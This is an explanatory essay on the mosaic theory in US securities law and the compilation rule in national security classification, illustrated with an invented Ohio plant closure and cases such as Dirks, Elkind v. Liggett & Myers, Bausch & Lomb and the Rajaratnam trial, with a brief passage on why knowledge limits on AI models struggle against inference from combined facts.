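# Mosaic doctrines in securities law and national security classification, and their use as precedents for limiting AI knowledge

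## Two legal rules about combining harmless facts

Two doctrines in United States law apply when someone combines harmless pieces of information and learns something important. In securities law, mosaic theory lets an investment analyst combine public facts with minor private ones and trade on the conclusion. In national security classification, the compilation rule lets a federal official declare a collection of facts secret even if no fact in it is secret on its own.

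An invented factory shows both at work. Harrowby Castings, a company with shares on the stock market, makes metal housings at a plant in a small Ohio town. Over one autumn an analyst who follows the company writes down five things:

- The company's annual report gives next June as the end of the plant's lease.
- The plant has advertised no jobs since March, while the company's other plant, in Tennessee, has advertised forty.
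- Minutes of the town planning board show that the company let its option on the neighbouring lot lapse.
- The caterer who runs the canteen mentions that her new contract, from January, is for six months. The old ones ran for two years.
- A haulier says that he now works for the plant month to month.

Hardly anyone would buy or sell a share on one of these facts alone, because leases often end and companies often negotiate with caterers. But together the facts point to a closure in June, which the company has not announced and which would probably move its share price.

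The analyst may act on that conclusion. The CFA Institute, a professional body that sets conduct rules for investment analysts, explains why in *Standard II(A) Material Nonpublic Information* (2024). Three of the five facts are public. The other two are nonpublic, since investors generally do not have them, but they are also immaterial, meaning they are not substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor. An analyst may use a significant conclusion drawn from such facts even if the same conclusion would have been inside information had it come straight from the company. One of the Institute's cases resembles Harrowby. An analyst of furniture makers reads financial reports, visits workshops and asks designers and retailers what is selling, and works out that one firm's next quarterly earnings will drop sharply. He does nothing wrong by telling clients to sell. In another case, the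 finance director of a manufacturer tells an analyst and the ten largest shareholders, in a private meeting, that the workforce will strike next Friday. The analyst must not use this information unless the company has made it public.

Now suppose the housings go into a missile. An engineer in the Army office that buys the missile puts the same five facts into a one-page table because she wants her superiors to find a second supplier. The table shows when the missile's only source of housings will shut, which a foreign government might want to know. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules she must follow. She cannot classify anything herself, but if she believes the table needs classification, she must protect it and promptly send it to an agency that can classify it. That agency then has 30 days to decide. An official there may mark the page Secret even though it matches the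 analyst's notebook line for line.

The order does not cover the notebook, because it applies only to information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. So the same five facts can be classified in a government file in the same week that the notebook's owner lawfully sells shares based on them.

Both rules bear on an inference made in 1954. Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, wanted to know which material fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reports that he identified lithium using only publicly available financial data. He traced the share prices of possible suppliers and found that one of them, Lithium Corporation of America, had risen from two or three dollars in August to about thirteen in December. Mosaic theory would protect such a conclusion.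 Newhard reports that the paper was immediately confiscated and destroyed. In Alchian's own recollection from 1996, reproduced on the teaching page *Event studies*, someone told him to withdraw the memorandum two days after he circulated it inside RAND. He was recalling events from four decades earlier, so neither version settles what happened. In both, the memorandum was a problem because of what it revealed, even though its sources were public.

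### One premise, opposite rules

Both doctrines rest on the observation, which few people dispute, that items of little use by themselves gain significance in combination, because the combination shows how they relate. David Pozen, a legal scholar whose abstract appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, calls this "a basic precept of intelligence gathering." Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts it as fact. He says the controversy begins when someone uses it to argue, for instance, that the government should withhold a record, silence a citizen who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collect information that people would otherwise keep to themselves.

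Securities law and classification policy reach opposite conclusions about combining harmless facts because they guard against different harms. The harm in insider trading is privileged access. A shareholder who sold Harrowby stock to someone with a friend in the boardroom lost to a buyer whose advantage no amount of work could have matched. The analyst gained an advantage by telephoning a caterer, which the shareholder could also have done. Securities law therefore looks at how a trader reached a conclusion, and combining harmless facts is a legitimate way to reach one.

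With classified information, the harm is that an adversary knows it. That harm is the same whether a foreign intelligence service bribed a director or read the minutes of a planning board, so an official looks at what the combined facts reveal and what damage would follow. The skilful analysis that clears an analyst under securities law is what the official fears.

Both rules have limits. An analyst who adds one material nonpublic fact to the five, such as the plant manager saying that everyone will be out by June, can no longer rely on mosaic theory. An official may classify a compilation only if it reveals something that the separate items do not, and Obama also barred classification that serves to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

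Lawyers also use "mosaic theory" for a third idea, which concerns the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. On this theory, prolonged surveillance can amount to a search because of what the accumulated data reveal. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* traces the idea to a case about nearly a month of GPS tracking. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search even when they obtain a short stretch of a phone's location history. According to the law firm analysis Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, the ruling may end the theory in practice. The theory concerns what the police may collect, and does not affect what an analyst may trade on or an official may classify.

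### Inside information and the people who trade

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that regulates American securities markets. Its *Insider Trading* defines illegal insider trading as buying or selling a security on the basis of material nonpublic information, in breach of a duty of trust and confidence. Passing on such information, or "tipping", can also be a violation. The SEC has brought cases against company officers, their friends and relatives, government employees, and staff at law, banking and printing firms who saw a client's documents before the public did.

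The agency says it pursues these cases because insider trading undermines confidence in the fairness of markets. The CFA Institute adds that investors who think the market favours insiders stay away from it, and that a market with fewer investors is worse at directing capital to the businesses that can use it. This reasoning also explains the leniency toward analysts, whose research brings information into prices and so makes the market work better for people who never read their reports.

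No single statute sets all this out. An official note in the federal regulations, at eCFR's *Duties of trust or confidence in misappropriation insider trading cases*, leaves most of the definition of insider trading to judicial opinions construing Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. The CFA Institute's professional standard is also stricter than the SEC's description of the offence. It forbids members to trade on material nonpublic information whether or not anyone breached a duty, so an analyst could break the standard without breaking the law.

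Analysts estimate what a company is worth and advise clients whether to buy, hold or sell. They start with annual reports, but they also question executives, visit plants, and talk to customers, suppliers and competitors, who often know things the company has not thought worth publishing. Since 2000, the SEC's Regulation FD has forbidden companies to give material news to selected market participants before disclosing it to the public. Analysts may still ask questions, and they need not share their conclusions. In the Institute's view, an investor who wants those conclusions can do the same work or become a client.

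### Who may classify, and at what level

Obama's order sets three levels of classification according to the damage that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to the national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order gives no scale for telling "serious" from "exceptionally grave", but it does require the official to be able to identify or describe the damage, so a feeling that something is sensitive is not enough. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information should not classify it, and one in doubt between two levels should choose the lower.

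Besides meeting the damage requirement, the information must belong to the government in the sense already described and fall into one of eight categories, among them weapons systems, intelligence sources and the vulnerabilities of installations. The person deciding must also hold what the order calls original classification authority. The President, the Vice President, and agency heads and officials whom the President designates have this authority and may delegate it to others in writing. Nineteen agencies reported only 1,661 such delegations for fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Of these, 694 were at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential.

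Most people who mark documents as classified are not among them. They copy or summarise material that is already secret, or they follow a classification guide, in which an agency lists its decisions item by item. An engineer with a table like the one about Harrowby would look in the guide first, but might not find a clear answer. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, examined nine guides in fiscal 2024 and found deficiencies in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. Nine guides from three organisations are a small sample, but everyday classification decisions depend on such guides.

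Officials who classify information normally set an end date, which is ten years away by default and up to twenty-five if they think it necessary. The 2009 order has remained in effect through several administrations, and in December 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) still described it as the guidance agencies follow.

### What anyone may ask the government for

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in force since 1967, any person, American or not, may write to a federal agency, describe the records they want and expect to receive them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The first exemption covers classified information. Others protect trade secrets, personal privacy and law enforcement work. Where only part of a record is exempt, the agency should black out that part and release the rest.

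FOIA covers only records that already exist. An agency does not have to analyse data for a requester or answer questions, so a person who suspects that the Army is about to lose a supplier cannot use FOIA to ask whether that is true. They can request delivery schedules, inspection reports and correspondence, and combine the information themselves. Agencies therefore sometimes refuse to release a record that looks trivial, because an adversary could combine it with others. When an agency defends such a refusal in court, it is making a mosaic argument, and judges have had to decide how far to accept it. An agency may even classify a record after someone has requested it, provided that the record has not already been made public through proper channels. In such cases, Obama required a separate decision on each document, with the agency's head, deputy head or senior responsible official participating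 in or directing the work.

### General knowledge and operational specifics

Both bodies of law draw a rough distinction between general knowledge and operational specifics. General knowledge is theory, principle and institutional description that holds across many cases, such as how a company winds down a plant or why an army worries about having only one supplier. Operational specifics are current facts about a named firm, system, person or place that someone could act on directly, such as the month Harrowby's furnaces will shut down.

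In securities law, the distinction helps determine whether information is material. The CFA Institute lists specificity among the main factors, along with the reliability of the source. A company insider's factual account of a large new contract is likely to be material, while a competitor's guess about the same contract probably is not. In one of the institute's cases, a fund manager hears from her doctor, who follows the markets casually, that a conglomerate will soon buy an oil company. After checking industry trends and asking other professionals, she is allowed to buy the shares, because the doctor's tip is too unreliable to be material. Information that was once important can also become outdated.

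Classification policy sometimes draws a similar line between general and specific information. Obama's order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security, and it lets them classify the vulnerabilities of particular installations and systems. But how general information is doesn't determine how dangerous it is. The same order lets officials classify scientific and technological matters that relate to national security, and it exempts "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction" from the usual time limits. A design concept may apply to many devices without naming any of them, and still be among the most dangerous kinds of information.

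People who want AI systems with limited knowledge face the same sorting problem. A developer might want a model that can explain supply chains but does not know which plant makes the only housing for a certain missile. Deleting that fact is not enough, as the analyst's notebook shows. Nobody would have listed the caterer's contract as a dangerous fact. The analyst turned five dull lines into a forecast by using general knowledge, for example that a company stops hiring at a plant before closing it. A model with that knowledge could reach the same forecast from facts that a user typed in, even if its training data contained nothing about Harrowby. A knowledge level, meaning a grade that decides who or what may have a piece of information, would not prevent this if developers attached it only to single facts. If they attached it to the general knowledge, the model could no longer explain how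 an ordinary business closes a factory.

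## Deciding what a company may tell an analyst and what the analyst may infer

Suppose the analyst who follows Harrowby Castings telephones the company's finance director and asks whether the Ohio plant has a future. The director knows that it will close in June. She has a few seconds to answer, and he will probably read something into a pause. What she may tell him depends on four questions, which a lawyer would take in this order:

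1. Is the item already public?
2. If not, is it material?
3. If so, would she breach a duty to shareholders by passing it on?
4. Does Regulation FD require the company to publish it?

A company official may tell anyone a fact that is public or immaterial, and most conversations involve only such facts. If she breaches a duty by telling an analyst a fact that is both nonpublic and material, she, and perhaps the analyst, could be charged with insider trading. Even without a breach, Regulation FD requires the company to make public any such fact it tells him.

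### Public facts and material facts

The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that introduced Regulation FD, defines information as nonpublic until someone has spread it in a way that makes it available to investors generally. Fleischman (1991), in *Ferreting in the Interstices of S.E.C. Attitudes to Securities Analysts*, a speech he gave as an SEC commissioner, described the agency's view that even when analysts have worked out a conclusion for themselves and told the market, it stays nonpublic until a company source confirms it. On this view, a director who confirms a plant closure that many analysts already suspect is still disclosing nonpublic information.

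Whether a fact is material depends on what investors already know. The test comes from the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute over what a company had to tell shareholders before they voted. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder might consider it important. The justices thought that too hypothetical and required a substantial likelihood that the shareholder would consider it important or, in other words, would think it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available." A material fact can therefore become immaterial as other information becomes public. If Harrowby's director confirms that the company let its option on the neighbouring lot lapse, she adds nothing to a mix that already includes the planning board's minutes.

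When an event that matters to investors may never happen, judges weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company, as the Supreme Court did with early merger talks in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). A one-in-five chance that Harrowby will lose the customer who buys half its castings may well be material, while a certain change of caterer is not. The justices named no figure at which a risk becomes material. In 2011 they again refused to draw a bright line, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* (2011), and held that reports of bad reactions to a drug company's cold remedy were material even though the numbers were not statistically significant.

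Loomis (1972), then an SEC commissioner, told investor relations staff in *Materiality and the SEC* that disclosure law would be impossible without a test to separate what investors care about, such as a company's earnings, from what they don't, such as what its president had for breakfast. Loomis traced the test's "reasonable investor" to the equally fictional reasonable man of the common law. In a case about the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur, the defendants argued that only long-term investors counted, but an appeals court decided that speculators counted too.

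Like the CFA Institute, Loomis thought it mattered how specific a fact was. The SEC had brought its insider trading cases over definite facts, such as a sharp reversal in one company's earnings, not over the many small facts that together lead an analyst to a judgement.

### When passing on a fact breaches a duty

Raymond Dirks analysed insurance shares for a New York broker. In March 1973 a former officer of the insurer Equity Funding of America told him that its managers had vastly overstated its assets and that regulators had failed to act on employees' complaints. Dirks visited the company's headquarters in Los Angeles, where senior managers denied the story but several employees confirmed it. While investigating, he talked openly to clients, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding securities. He also urged the *Wall Street Journal*'s bureau chief to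 print the allegations, but the journalist feared a libel suit and could not believe that so large a fraud had gone unnoticed. Within two weeks the share price fell from $26 to less than $15. State authorities then seized the company's records and found the fraud.

The SEC censured Dirks because, in its view, anyone who knowingly receives inside information from an insider takes on the insider's duty to publish the information or refrain from trading. The Supreme Court overturned the censure in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). Six of the nine justices held that the recipient of a tip has a duty only if the insider breached one by giving it, and if the recipient knows or should know about the breach. Whether there was a breach depends largely on the insider's purpose. She must gain something personally from the disclosure, such as money or a reputation that will raise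 her later earnings. A gift of the information to a relative or friend who trades also counts. The Equity Funding employees wanted to expose a crime, so they had breached no duty to shareholders, and neither had Dirks.

The majority did not read the law as guaranteeing all traders equal information. The justices reasoned that analysts commonly learn by questioning company officials, and that a ban on using what they heard could discourage work the SEC considered necessary to a healthy market. The agency had replied that analysts could still ask for minor facts to fill the "interstices in analysis", but the justices called that assurance "inherently imprecise" because neither the official nor the analyst could be sure whether a disclosure was permitted.

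Fleischman recalled that before 1983, when he was in private practice, he used to advise companies that were angry with an analyst to tell her something material, tell her it was material, and call her boss to say so. Under the SEC's broader rule, her whole firm would then have to stop trading the shares until someone published the news. After *Dirks*, he had to tell those clients that the tactic no longer worked, because the analyst could ignore them and pass the information on.

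The SEC now had to show what the insider stood to gain, which the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People* describes as the kind of inquiry into motive the agency had long hoped to avoid. Fleischman thought its lawyers had found a way around this requirement. A new official wants to build a reputation, he observed, a long-serving one wants to prove that she still deserves hers, and one who has misled analysts wants to win his back. The SEC could therefore allege a benefit in any case. In March 1991 it did so against an executive named Stevens, who had telephoned analysts with news of his company's quarterly results, allegedly to protect and enhance his standing as a manager. By then, Fleischman believed, the agency was unlikely to prosecute another analyst like Dirks and would instead pursue the company official who had talked to him.

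### What Regulation FD added

By the late 1990s many companies were giving favoured analysts and large investors early warning of their earnings. The people they told could profit at the expense of everyone else, much as insider traders do, but after *Dirks* it was far from clear that the practice was illegal. The SEC proposed a rule to end it, arguing that, like insider trading, it reduced investors' confidence in the market. The SEC also argued that managers could use information as a reward, and that analysts who depended on it might hesitate to criticise. Some companies reportedly shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings. The SEC added that companies no longer needed analysts to carry news to the public, because they could broadcast conference calls over the internet. Nearly 6,000 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Most were individual investors, and almost all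 of those wanted the rule.

Regulation FD covers senior officials and those employees or agents who regularly deal with investors or market professionals. If one of them gives material nonpublic information to an analyst, a fund manager or a shareholder who can be expected to trade on it, the company must publish the same information. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure is intentional. If the disclosure is unintentional, the company has until 24 hours after a senior official realises the mistake, or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later. An official may still share such information with someone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential. Harrowby's caterer and haulier fall outside the regulation because their work does not involve talking to investors.

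The agency then had to explain how analysts could go on combining small facts. It said that a company cannot make material information immaterial by "breaking it into ostensibly non-material pieces." But the company may give an analyst an immaterial piece even if, without the company's knowledge, that piece completes a mosaic that is material as a whole.

Suppose the director at Harrowby decides not to tell the analyst outright that the plant will close. Instead she mentions on Monday that the company has stopped negotiating over the lease, on Wednesday that the contract to maintain the furnaces ends in June, and on Friday that the foremen have been looking at houses in Tennessee. She has told him about the closure in instalments, and the company has broken the rule. Suppose instead that he asks about staff welfare and she complains that the caterer would accept only a six-month contract.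 The remark seems insignificant to her, but he has read the planning minutes and counted the job advertisements, and he concludes that the plant will close. He may keep his conclusion and trade on it.

In a harder case between these two, the director knows exactly which fact the analyst lacks and supplies it. The SEC's word "unbeknownst" suggests that the director's knowledge would count against her. But the SEC also reasoned that materiality is an objective test based on the reasonable investor, so an immaterial fact remains immaterial even when a skilled listener sees its significance. On that reasoning, she may supply the fact even knowingly, unless a court sees it as the last instalment of a larger disclosure. The SEC did not say which view should prevail.

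The SEC protects analysts mainly by judging a company's answers by their importance to an ordinary investor. It did not want to discourage the "persistence, knowledge, and insight" that it said analysts bring. A company can therefore lawfully give an analyst information that an ordinary investor would find unimportant, even if the analyst can infer more from it. Had the SEC judged each answer by what the best-informed listener could infer, as classification officials do with secrets, a cautious company would have told analysts very little.

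Securities firms, lawyers and some companies asked for something firmer, such as an exclusive list of material facts, because an official on the telephone has no time to study case law. The SEC refused. A list would always catch some harmless facts and miss some important ones, it argued, borrowing the point from *Basic*. One new contract may transform a company while another changes nothing. The agency did name seven kinds of information to review carefully:

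- earnings
- mergers, acquisitions, joint ventures and changes in assets
- new products and discoveries, and news about customers or suppliers
- changes in control or management
- a change of auditor, or an auditor's notice that the company may no longer rely on an audit report
- events affecting the company's own securities, such as a default or a change in dividends
- bankruptcy or receivership

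It added that nothing on the list is automatically material.

The SEC gave company officials leniency for honest mistakes instead of certainty about what they may say. A disclosure is intentional only if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. If she wrongly judges a fact to be immaterial, the SEC will hold that mistake against her only if no reasonable person in her position would have made it. A mistake that would be reckless in a prepared statement may be forgivable in an answer to an unexpected question. Investors cannot sue under the SEC's general fraud rule over a breach of Regulation FD alone, so a company that misjudges a close case does not face a class action for that mistake.

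### Two telephone calls about Liggett & Myers

A case from before *Dirks* and Regulation FD shows the fine line judges have drawn between a hint and a tip. In 1969 the officers of Liggett & Myers, a cigarette maker that also had liquor and dog food businesses, decided that the market undervalued its shares. They began inviting analysts to meetings and checking their draft reports. Earnings reached a record $4.22 a share in 1971, and after a strong first quarter in 1972, analysts were predicting a rise of about 10 per cent for the year. But April earnings were 3 cents a share, down from 30 cents a year earlier. Liggett cut its internal forecast for the year from $4.30 to $3.95 and did not announce the change.

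On 10 July Peter Barry, an analyst at Kuhn Loeb, telephoned Liggett's director of corporate communications, Daniel Provost. Provost agreed that J&B sales were slowing because customers had stocked up earlier in the year, and that a new competing dog food was hurting Alpo. Barry asked whether a projected 10 per cent fall in earnings was realistic, and Provost gave a noncommittal reply. Provost also mentioned that Liggett would issue a preliminary earnings statement in a week or so. Barry knew of no earlier one from Liggett, so he deduced that the figures would be bad.

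A week later Robert Cummins of Loeb Rhoades asked Ralph Moore, the chief financial officer, more directly whether there was a possibility that second-quarter earnings would be down. Moore said yes. Cummins asked whether it was a good possibility, and Moore grudgingly said yes again and asked him to keep it confidential. The next afternoon Liggett published its figures, which showed that first-half earnings had fallen from $1.82 a share to about $1.46.

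Arnold Elkind sued on behalf of people who had bought shares in the meantime. The trial judge held that both Provost and Moore had given unlawful tips. In *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers, Inc.* (1980), the Second Circuit cleared Provost but upheld the finding against Moore.

The appeals judges thought that Provost had told Barry almost nothing new. Everyone who followed the shares already knew about the problems with Scotch and dog food, and Provost put no number on either. Saying that figures were coming, without giving them, added little to what investors could tell from a share price that had been falling for two weeks. Barry attached importance to the statement only because he believed it was unprecedented. That insight was his own, and no evidence showed that Provost realised it. The behaviour of Barry's clients also suggested that the information was minor, since two of them held more than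 600,000 shares between them and sold none, and a third sold 100.

Moore, by contrast, had spoken about earnings themselves, shortly before their release. His request for secrecy strengthened the impression that the earnings were worse than the market expected. After Cummins spoke by phone with a stockbroker, the broker sold 1,800 shares for his customers.

Even so, the Second Circuit admitted "considerable room for doubt" about Moore's call. It conceded that the wires the two analysts sent their firms afterwards were substantially the same. If anything, the wire that followed the lawful call was more exact. In it, Barry wrote that quarterly earnings might be down by as much as 10 per cent, and he cut his estimate for the year from $4.60 to between $4.40 and $4.50. Cummins wrote that quarterly earnings might be lower than last year's and that he had less confidence in his estimate of $4.65,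 but he gave no new number. Both advised that investors could keep their shares.

Someone who read only the wires could not have guessed which official had broken the law. That fits the mosaic theory, since Barry had deduced what Cummins was told. But it is hard on officials, because the evidence against Moore included things he could not have known when he spoke, above all whether someone would sell. His request for confidentiality, which he may have thought prudent, became evidence that he knew the information was valuable.

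The Second Circuit also reduced what a company could owe for a mistake. The trial judge had awarded $740,000, plus about $300,000 in interest, by comparing what buyers paid with the share price eight trading days after the announcement. The Second Circuit objected that a hint is worth much less than the full news. The judges remarked that one could not work out how people would have reacted to hearing that the *Titanic* was near an iceberg from how they reacted when it sank. They limited recovery to what the people who received the tip had gained by selling early, which was about $9.35 on each of 1,800 shares, or $16,830. They sent the case back for the trial court to settle the damages within that limit.

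The court also warned about Liggett's practice of checking analysts' draft reports. An official who uses inside knowledge to correct an error may be tipping the analyst, while one who lets the error stand may appear to endorse it. Liggett was not held liable for this practice because its policy was to correct facts but not earnings forecasts.

### Late products and a leaked forecast at Bausch & Lomb

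The *Elkind* judges drew on an earlier case about the optical company Bausch & Lomb. Its shares had risen from $46 in March 1971 to $194.75 the following January because of the success of Soflens, the first soft contact lens approved for sale in the United States. Then newspapers reported doubts about the safety of soft lenses, rivals prepared to enter the market, and the share price fell steeply. The company's own earnings forecast for the first quarter of 1972 dropped from $1.04 a share in January to 74 cents in March. Daniel Schuman, the chairman, received the lower figure on 13 March. Two days later he began a series of interviews with analysts, which his secretary had arranged while he was on holiday.

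Schuman was reluctant to talk, and when the analyst Lewis Sanders estimated earnings of 75 cents a share for the quarter, a cent from the secret figure, he declined to comment. He then met Byron Wien and Richard Clancy, partners in an investment firm, and the SEC later accused him of making seven improper disclosures in that conversation. According to the agency, he told them that an estimate of $5 a share for the year was optimistic and that $3 was too low. He also allegedly revealed that the company was lowering its own forecast and that Soflens sales had flattened to less than one lens per practitioner per week. Finally, he allegedly said that two new products, a lens for cataract patients and a smaller starter kit for practitioners, would not come out in the first quarter.

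In *Securities and Exchange Com'n v. Bausch & Lomb, Inc* (1976), the Southern District of New York rejected every item on the list. The judge did not believe that Schuman had disclosed any earnings estimate. Wien and Clancy already knew that bad publicity was hurting sales, and had come to lecture him about it. Clancy could not remember discussing the late cataract lens. The company had forecast first-quarter sales of $480,000 for the lens and $540,000 for the kit, which was also late. Together these were about 2.4 per cent of the $42.96 million that the company sold in the quarter.

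The Second Circuit agreed in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Bausch & Lomb Incorporated* (1977). The judges acknowledged that the products would have brought in a considerably larger share of profits than of sales, but they still thought the effect on the quarter too small to interest an investor. They also noted that the analysts had reached different conclusions. Sanders repeated his advice to buy, Wien wanted to sell everything, and Clancy wanted to sell a third. The judges took this disagreement as a sign that Schuman had told them nothing material. The inference is reasonable but weak, because investors can also disagree about important news.

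The trial judge made separate findings about the morning and afternoon of 16 March. In the morning Schuman spent about two hours with David MacCallum, an analyst who had already decided to stop recommending the shares. They discussed what investors already knew, and the judge found no proof that Schuman had disclosed too much. MacCallum then told his firm that he was cutting his quarterly estimate from 90 cents to between 60 and 70. Within hours Schuman heard a rumour that he had leaked a figure of 60 cents. He telephoned MacCallum, intending to put out a correct figure, and MacCallum told him that the estimate was his own. Schuman, badly agitated, blurted out that 70 to 80 cents was closer. A few minutes later he rang back and changed the range to 65 to 75, then gave the new range to a *Wall Street Journal* columnist for publication.

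That was a disclosure of material nonpublic information. The trial judge wrote that earnings estimates are "among the most material of all conceivable revelations." He nevertheless found no violation, because Schuman had not meant to deceive anyone, and he denied the SEC an injunction. The Second Circuit upheld the denial on the narrower ground that Schuman was unlikely to repeat his mistake. It did not decide whether the SEC had to prove intent.

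Wachtell Lipton's *Discussions With Securities Analysts; The Bausch & Lomb Decision* (1976), a law firm's famous letter to clients written four days after the judgment, gets part of the case wrong. It fairly reports that the judge approved the "mosaic" theory, although he wrote of a jigsaw puzzle, whose pieces mean little to an ordinary investor and more to a skilled analyst. But it also told clients that Schuman had indicated to analysts that the company's projections were down and that some of their estimates were too high. The appeals judges found that the evidence supported neither claim. A company that relied on the letter might have concluded that its chairman could safely say such things.

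Schuman escaped liability and Moore did not, even though Schuman gave an analyst an actual earnings range and Moore only confirmed a vague suspicion. Part of the explanation is that Schuman then went straight to a newspaper and the SEC could not prove that anyone had sold because of the leak, whereas Moore asked for secrecy and a broker sold.

### How predictable the line is

An official may clearly discuss problems that everyone following the shares already knows about, and she clearly must not give one analyst an earnings figure. Experienced people have often guessed wrong about disclosures between these extremes. The trial and appeals judges in *Elkind* disagreed about Provost's call on the same facts. The Second Circuit described an official's meeting with an analyst as "a fencing match conducted on a tightrope" and called materiality one of the most unpredictable concepts in securities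 law.

Uncertainty about what a company may tell an analyst costs money even when nobody loses in court. Before the Bausch & Lomb trial, Wien and Clancy accepted permanent injunctions against future fraud in the company's shares. The judge then found that Schuman had told them nothing material. Wachtell Lipton argued that most defendants settled this way to avoid embarrassment and expense, and that the settlements were then treated as precedents although no judge had tested them.

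Officials also reversed their advice on one of the most common questions analysts ask, though the definition of materiality barely changed between 1968 and 2000. In 1968 Loomis, then the SEC's general counsel, thought it "entirely proper" for an analyst who had estimated earnings of $5 a share to ask the company whether he was in the ball park, according to the Southern District of New York. In 2000 the SEC warned that a company would probably violate Regulation FD by telling an analyst privately that earnings would be higher than forecast, lower, or even the same.

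Fleischman made the sharpest complaint about the years before the regulation. He argued that the SEC firmly supported analysts' work in general but had never considered any particular example of it legitimate. He said the agency wanted to keep officials on the tightrope and was "trying hard to electrify" it. He was speaking for himself, and he half admitted that he was exaggerating. But he had watched finance directors go over costs and order books with analysts week after week, always at risk that one number among hundreds would turn out to be material. He thought this fear did more harm, by suppressing useful information, than the occasional abuse did.

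Fleischman cited Donald Langevoort, a law professor, who doubted that analysts share what they learn as widely as the justices in *Dirks* assumed. Large institutions probably hear an analyst's findings before small clients do, and some analysts work for only one institution. The case for protecting an analyst's private conversation with a company is weaker when nobody else benefits from it.

Regulation FD addressed part of Fleischman's complaint. The SEC now stated in writing that an analyst may complete a mosaic, and it promised not to punish officials for honest errors in close cases. It also made the treatment of earnings more predictable by warning officials not to discuss them privately with analysts. Moore's "good possibility" would almost certainly break the regulation today, and nobody would have to show that he gained from saying it. Provost's call remains harder to judge. His remarks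 about Scotch and dog food would probably be allowed. But the SEC's warning also covers indirect guidance whose meaning is apparent, and Provost had let an analyst suggest a 10 per cent fall in earnings to him. Refusing to discuss earnings at all would have been safer than giving a noncommittal answer.

Companies and the financial firms that talk to them now rely on procedure. Vollmer (2021) says in *Explaining Dirks* that hedge funds, brokers and analysts need written policies to keep what they hear from looking like a tip. For planned announcements such as quarterly earnings, the SEC suggested that companies first issue a press release with the figures, then give the public notice of a conference call, and then let anyone listen while analysts ask questions. If the finance director lets slip another material detail about the results during the call, everybody hears it at once.

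## When the mosaic theory fails as a defence to insider trading

The mosaic theory usually fails as a defence because one piece of the mosaic is itself material and nonpublic, and came from someone who should have kept it secret. Once the manager of Harrowby's Ohio plant has told the analyst, as a favour, that the plant will close, the theory no longer protects the analyst, even if his own five facts had already convinced him. Neither the quality of his other research nor his sincere belief that he would have sold anyway makes a difference. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if he was aware of it when he traded. The main exception covers trades he had committed to before he learned it, for example in a written plan.

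### The Galleon trial

Raj Rajaratnam founded the Galleon Group, a family of hedge funds that invested billions of dollars and employed dozens of analysts, traders and portfolio managers. Prosecutors alleged that between 2003 and 2009 he also collected tips from people with access to company secrets. In *United States v. Rajaratnam* (2013), the Second Circuit lists the alleged sources as a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, an Intel executive, a portfolio manager at another hedge fund, and several current and former Galleon employees.

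At Rajaratnam's 2011 trial in New York, his lawyer, John Dowd, argued that his client had traded on research. Courthouse News' *Mosaic Defense?*, written while the jury was out, describes the argument as setting hundreds of public facts against relatively few tips. Dowd applied it to the largest trade in the case, in shares of the graphics chipmaker ATI Technologies. *Defense presses trial jury to acquit Rajaratnam* (Stempel and McCool, 2011) reports that prosecutors attributed $22.9 million of Rajaratnam's $63.8 million in illicit gains to this trade. ATI announced a $5.4 billion merger with Advanced Micro Devices in July 2006. Dowd pointed out that the press had speculated about a deal for months and that Rajaratnam already owned ATI shares by March. He called the early talks too preliminary to be material. He also said that ATI had been buying back its own shares and had not been put on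 trial for it.

These arguments were respectable, but each could be answered under the law. Press speculation is worth less than information from someone who knows the talks are real. Under *Basic*, early talks can be material if the deal would be large enough. An investor who already owns shares may still buy more because of a tip.

Dowd also had to explain away more than forty recordings from the FBI's tap on Rajaratnam's mobile phone. In one from July 2008, quoted in Financial Advisor's *Rajaratnam Gets 11-Year Prison Term for Insider Trading*, the hedge fund manager Danielle Chiesi told him that Akamai Technologies was about to lower its forecast. "They're gonna guide down," she said. "I just got a tip from my guy." Adam Smith, a former Galleon portfolio manager who had pleaded guilty, told the jury that research was like doing your homework ahead of time, while "getting the number",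 meaning a company's revenue before it was published, was "more like cheating on the test."

Prosecutors also said the tapes showed Rajaratnam creating an "e-mail trail" to elude investigators. If so, some of the paperwork that made his trades look research-based was meant to mislead investigators.

After deliberating for 12 days, the jury found Raj Rajaratnam guilty on all 14 counts of conspiracy and securities fraud (Los Angeles Times, *Galleon hedge fund billionaire Raj Rajaratnam found guilty in insider trading case*, 2011). Judge Richard Holwell sentenced him to 11 years, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York called the longest prison term ever given for insider trading (*Hedge Fund Founder Raj Rajaratnam Sentenced in Manhattan Federal Court*, 2011).

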